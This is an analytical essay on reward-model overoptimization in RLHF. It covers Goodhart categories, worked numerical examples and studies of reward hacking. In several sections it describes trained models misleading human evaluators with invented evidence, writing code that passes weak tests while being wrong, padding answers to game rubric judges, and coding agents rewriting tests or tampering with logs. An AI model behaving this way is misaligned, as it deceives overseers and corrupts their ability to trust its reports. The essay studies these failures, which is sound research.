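Importance weighting and synthetic comparisons are both meant to give the reward model a low average error on the current policy's responses, but a model with a low average error can still make a few large errors that optimization exploits.

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 kinds of response equally often, and one kind is a full point worse than the others, which are equally good. One reward model overrates the bad kind by 2 points and errs by 0.1, in either direction, on each of the others. A second errs by 0.3 on every kind. Their average absolute errors are 0.10 and 0.30. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the first model produces the bad kind 93% of the time, while the optimal policy under the second almost never does.

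In adversarial training of a reward model, engineers search for responses that the model greatly overrates, often by training another policy to find them. They then add these responses to the data with low labels and refit the model. The search can find an error before the main policy does, whereas importance weighting can only emphasize responses already in the data.

The search has to stay close to what a policy might write. Correcting the score of a string that the language model would almost never write, like the one Kwa and colleagues found, would not help the policy and might reduce accuracy on ordinary responses. Too much caution also hurts, as with the standard robust method, which peaked at 0.79.

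Adversarial training also needs a way to establish that the responses it finds are bad. Disagreement within an ensemble can do this with little effort, but it misses errors that all the members share. Engineers can also deliberately damage good answers and label the damaged versions as worse, which works for faults they already know about. Wang and colleagues point out that methods for improving the proxy, including robust reward modeling, typically need additional data, models or training stages. If every available model overrates responses with a particular fault and nobody has anticipated it, the additional data would have to include new human judgments.

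## What overoptimization occurs without distribution shift?

Overoptimization can occur even when the reward model has seen plenty of responses like the ones the policy writes. If the raters were mistaken, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will train the policy to repeat whatever misled them. Tests and written rubrics can also reward bad answers, although they involve no preference data for the policy's responses to drift away from. Random errors in the scores have a milder effect, making every gain in score larger than the real improvement.

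### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection to the goal:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy value also means choosing high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
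- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a gauge may read too low when the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as a teacher who changes students' test scores.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

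Of these, only extremal Goodhart requires moving outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In "model insufficiency", someone fits a simplified relationship to a limited range of observations, as in the earlier example of a reward model that can only multiply the number of caveats by a constant. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes outside the observed range, so even a perfect fit within that range fails beyond it.

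Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret the two terms in their fitted curves. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, so they interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and the coefficient a as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They equated extremal Goodhart with the reward model's failures on out-of-distribution responses, and expected it to cause most of the b term, which eventually makes the gold score fall. But they did not separately measure how much of the shortfall came from noise on ordinary responses and how much from errors on unfamiliar ones.

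The split between the two terms is also partly arbitrary for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, a is the slope at the start of the curve. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope there, and a is instead the average slope up to a divergence of one nat. If divergence were measured in bits, a would be the average slope up to one bit, or 0.69 nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this slope is 9% higher, so the same gold scores would appear to contain less regressional Goodhart.

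### Selecting for noise

Suppose a response has true value X and the reward model gives it the score X + Z, where the error Z is independent of X and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues derive the expected true value of a response with score s:

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the average share of a gain in score that is a real improvement in the response. If X and Z have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average.

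If the true value and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, the highest-scoring of 16 draws has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws has an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. With a perfect reward model, the average true values would be 1.77 and 3.24. Noise therefore removes 29% of the possible improvement in both cases, while the gap between score and true value grows from 1.25 to 2.29.

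Independent normal noise slows improvement in the true value but never reverses it, because part of each gain in score is real as long as responses differ in quality. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true value, 10% of each gain would be real.

Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Because their gold scores did fall, they infer that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect occurred. The noise can violate the assumptions even when all the responses are familiar to the reward model, for instance if its size depends on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also shows that this can happen if the noise has a heavier tail than the true value. The fall in gold scores therefore rules out the simplest noise model but doesn't by itself establish that the reward model failed on unfamiliar responses.

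Under the normal model, engineers could predict before any optimization what share of each gain would be real. If the reward model correctly ranks a fraction a of fresh pairs from the reference policy, that share is sin²(π(a − 1/2)). Half of each gain would be real with a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and 21% with one that ranks 65% correctly. A shortfall much larger than predicted would point to errors that don't show up in the reference policy's responses. The test needs reliable labels, such as those of a gold model, because disagreement among human raters also lowers a.

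*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In the equal-variance example, the correction halves every score's distance from the average. This makes the forecast of the improvement unbiased but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n sampling still picks the same response. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one response scores 3 with a noise variance of 3, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 1. Their expected true values are 0.75 and 1, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice. The pessimistic scores from ensembles are a rough version of this correction.

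### When the raters are wrong

Averaging over more data reduces random noise, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make, such as preferring longer answers even when they aren't better.

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer equally often: a correct answer worth 1, an answer with an obvious mistake worth 0, and a confident answer with a hidden mistake worth 0.4. Raters miss the hidden mistake and slightly prefer the confident tone. The reward model fits their preferences exactly, scoring the three answers 1, 0 and 1.2, so it correctly predicts that they will choose the confident answer over the correct one 55% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy as the KL penalty β weakens.

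| β | Correct | Obvious mistake | Hidden mistake | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.386 | 0.142 | 0.472 | 0.952 | 0.575 |
| 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.041 | 0.585 | 1.076 | 0.609 |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 1.176 | 0.472 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 1.196 | 0.411 |

The true value rises while the policy is mostly making fewer obvious mistakes. It falls once the policy starts replacing correct answers with confident wrong ones, and it ends below the reference policy's value. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall, but here the reward model has no unfamiliar responses to score. Each of the three kinds of answer made up a third of its training data, and no answer becomes more than three times as likely as at the start. Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy would not change the scores.

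Experiments with gold models leave out such mistakes by raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured correctness separately from human approval on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit determined the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 tests on average).

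The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one for each task. For questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programs, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written an average of 2.4 simple tests.

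Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and weren't told which model had produced the work. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training. The false positive rate in the table is how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

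| | Questions, task ratings | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely improved. Reduced attention doesn't explain this, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people don't explain it either, because the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators in the three settings. Training models on correctness itself improved correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem,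 rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence than the original model did, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, a similar probe had detected deliberately planted bad behavior almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing.

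Some of these failures may still involve distribution shift. Chatbot Arena probably contains few arguments about long passages, so a reward model trained on it may have been extrapolating. But the evaluators also approved of the outputs more often, so retraining the reward model on their judgments would not have lowered the scores of the misleading answers. Lowering them would require better evaluators or giving evaluators more time.

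The evaluators also worked under difficult conditions. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read carefully in three minutes. The evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the original model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People with more time or expertise would presumably be harder to mislead. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback used in practice comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgment.

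### Tests and rubrics as rewards

The programming reward in this experiment is a clearer example of overoptimization without distribution shift, because it accurately measures whether code passes the two tests, whichever policy wrote the code. The error, which existed before training began, is treating two passed tests as proof that a program is correct.

Training against the two tests also made the model's incorrect programs more likely to pass other simple tests. These programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed every evaluator's test but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluators' tests early on. The trained model's incorrect programs also had more complicated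 control flow and fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which training had taught the model to pass.

Weak tests are also common in more recent training data, such as the generated terminal tasks that Ivison and colleagues had to repair. Wang and colleagues' survey lists more direct exploits by coding agents, such as rewriting the tests or tampering with logs.

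The survey also describes how a checker that looks only at final answers gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score if they reach the same conclusion. Optimization then doesn't favor the valid proof, and will tend toward whichever is easier to produce. This problem comes from what the checker measures, so it would occur even if the starting policy frequently produced both kinds of argument.

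Rubrics are a middle case between tests and reward models. Someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a language model judges whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these responses against the same criteria.

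Both scores rose at first. The gold score, given by the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

When the training judge and the stronger judge disagreed, the training judge had nearly always accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected, which favored the policy. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions every response reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in the rubrics for many prompts, so one template can earn credit on all of them.

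The gold score was measured on prompts that weren't used in training, so it might have fallen partly because the policy learned habits that suited the training prompts and transferred badly. That can't explain why the training judge's score kept rising on the same responses. But the experiment doesn't establish how quality changed on the training prompts, where the average reward reached 98%, because the gold score doesn't cover them. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the gap between their scores doesn't capture faults that the rubrics omit.

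Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the gold curve up or down but could not bend it downward. They acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes, and they don't treat this judge as ground truth. It is also hard to tell whether the training judge faced a distribution shift. It was not fitted to the starting policy's responses, so there was no preference dataset for the policy to move away from. But it is a neural network that learned from text, and it may judge pages of empty headers less reliably than ordinary answers.

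To address this, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no template would earn the same credit every time. With half left out, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science, while the peaks hardly changed. This reduced overoptimization without new labels or a term that limits the distance from the starting policy. But they ran each setting only once, and they describe their explanation of the benefit as an intuition.

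### A definition with no training data in it

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines hacking without reference to a training distribution. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if some change of policy within the set raises the expected value of one function and lowers that of the other.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the latter, so the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room, because skipping a rewarded room can gain the owner at most the kitchen, which is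 worth the same.

Randomness changes this result. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 on both, so switching to that would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set includes all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. The same holds if the set is limited to policies with nearly maximal proxy reward or to nearly deterministic policies. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, they prove that some unhackable proxy is neither indifferent nor equivalent to the true reward.

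Language models are stochastic policies, so the general result applies to them, and it is strict enough that a proxy can rank responses perfectly and still be hackable. Suppose three responses have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a proxy scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A policy that always gives the middle response has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.6. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% has a proxy reward and a true value of 0.54. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true value, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

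Yet optimizing this proxy with a KL penalty would never reduce the true value. The true value would fall only if its covariance with the proxy turned negative, which can't happen when the two rank all responses in the same order. The policy would end up always giving the best response. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict.

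The theorem therefore shows that a mismatch between two reward functions is enough to make hacking possible, whatever data the proxy came from. How often training hacks the proxy depends on which policies it reaches. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions should account for how likely optimization is to encounter each policy, which would make them depend on the starting policy again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does something similar by applying the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Hacking then means that the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

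### Can the explanation still be tested?

Defenders of the distribution-shift explanation can reply that in all these cases the policy moves into a region where the grader is unreliable, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or a person. The survey by Wang and colleagues comes close to this view. It counts human ratings, AI judges and programmatic checks as sources of proxy reward, and attributes their failure to optimization reaching outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. A unit test has no training data, so for tests "region" would have to be defined differently.

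Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer who writes a reward has some ordinary distribution of behavior in mind, and that the reward is a reasonable proxy because it correlates with the goal under that distribution. In their traffic simulation, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the designer who rewarded average speed had no reason to consider that behavior. The base policy, which represents ordinary behavior, thus plays the role of the training data for written rewards as well as learned ones.

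The loosest form of the reply can't be wrong. Whenever the proxy reward rises and quality falls, the grader's average error must have risen, so the policy must now give more of the responses that the grader overrates. If "unreliable region" just means those responses, the explanation only restates that the proxy reward rose while quality fell.

The explanation is testable only if it defines the region before anyone looks at the errors, for example as the responses that were rare under the reference policy. Under that definition, it predicts that the overrated responses were rare at the start. The example with the hidden mistake contradicts this, because the overrated answer already made up a third of the output.

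Laidlaw and colleagues choose their base policy in advance, so their definition of hacking is testable. But a correlation can break down under optimization even when the policy produces only familiar kinds of answer. In the hidden-mistake example, the correlation between score and true value falls from 0.70 under the reference policy to almost exactly −1 at β = 0.05, although every kind of answer was familiar from the start. Optimization removed the obvious mistakes, which had produced the positive correlation, and left two kinds of answer that the raters rank in the wrong order.

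The broad version of the explanation fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues well, since human evaluators accepted the policy's wrong answers much more often after training than before. But under the broad version, the usual remedy of collecting new comparisons would not work, because the same people would repeat their errors.

For the rubric experiment, one could take the starting policy's answers that were already mostly headers and lists, and compare the training judge's errors on them with its errors on similar answers from the trained policy. If the judge overrated both equally, training only made an existing error more common. If it overrated the trained policy's answers more, training had produced answers that the judge grades less reliably, as the distribution-shift explanation predicts.
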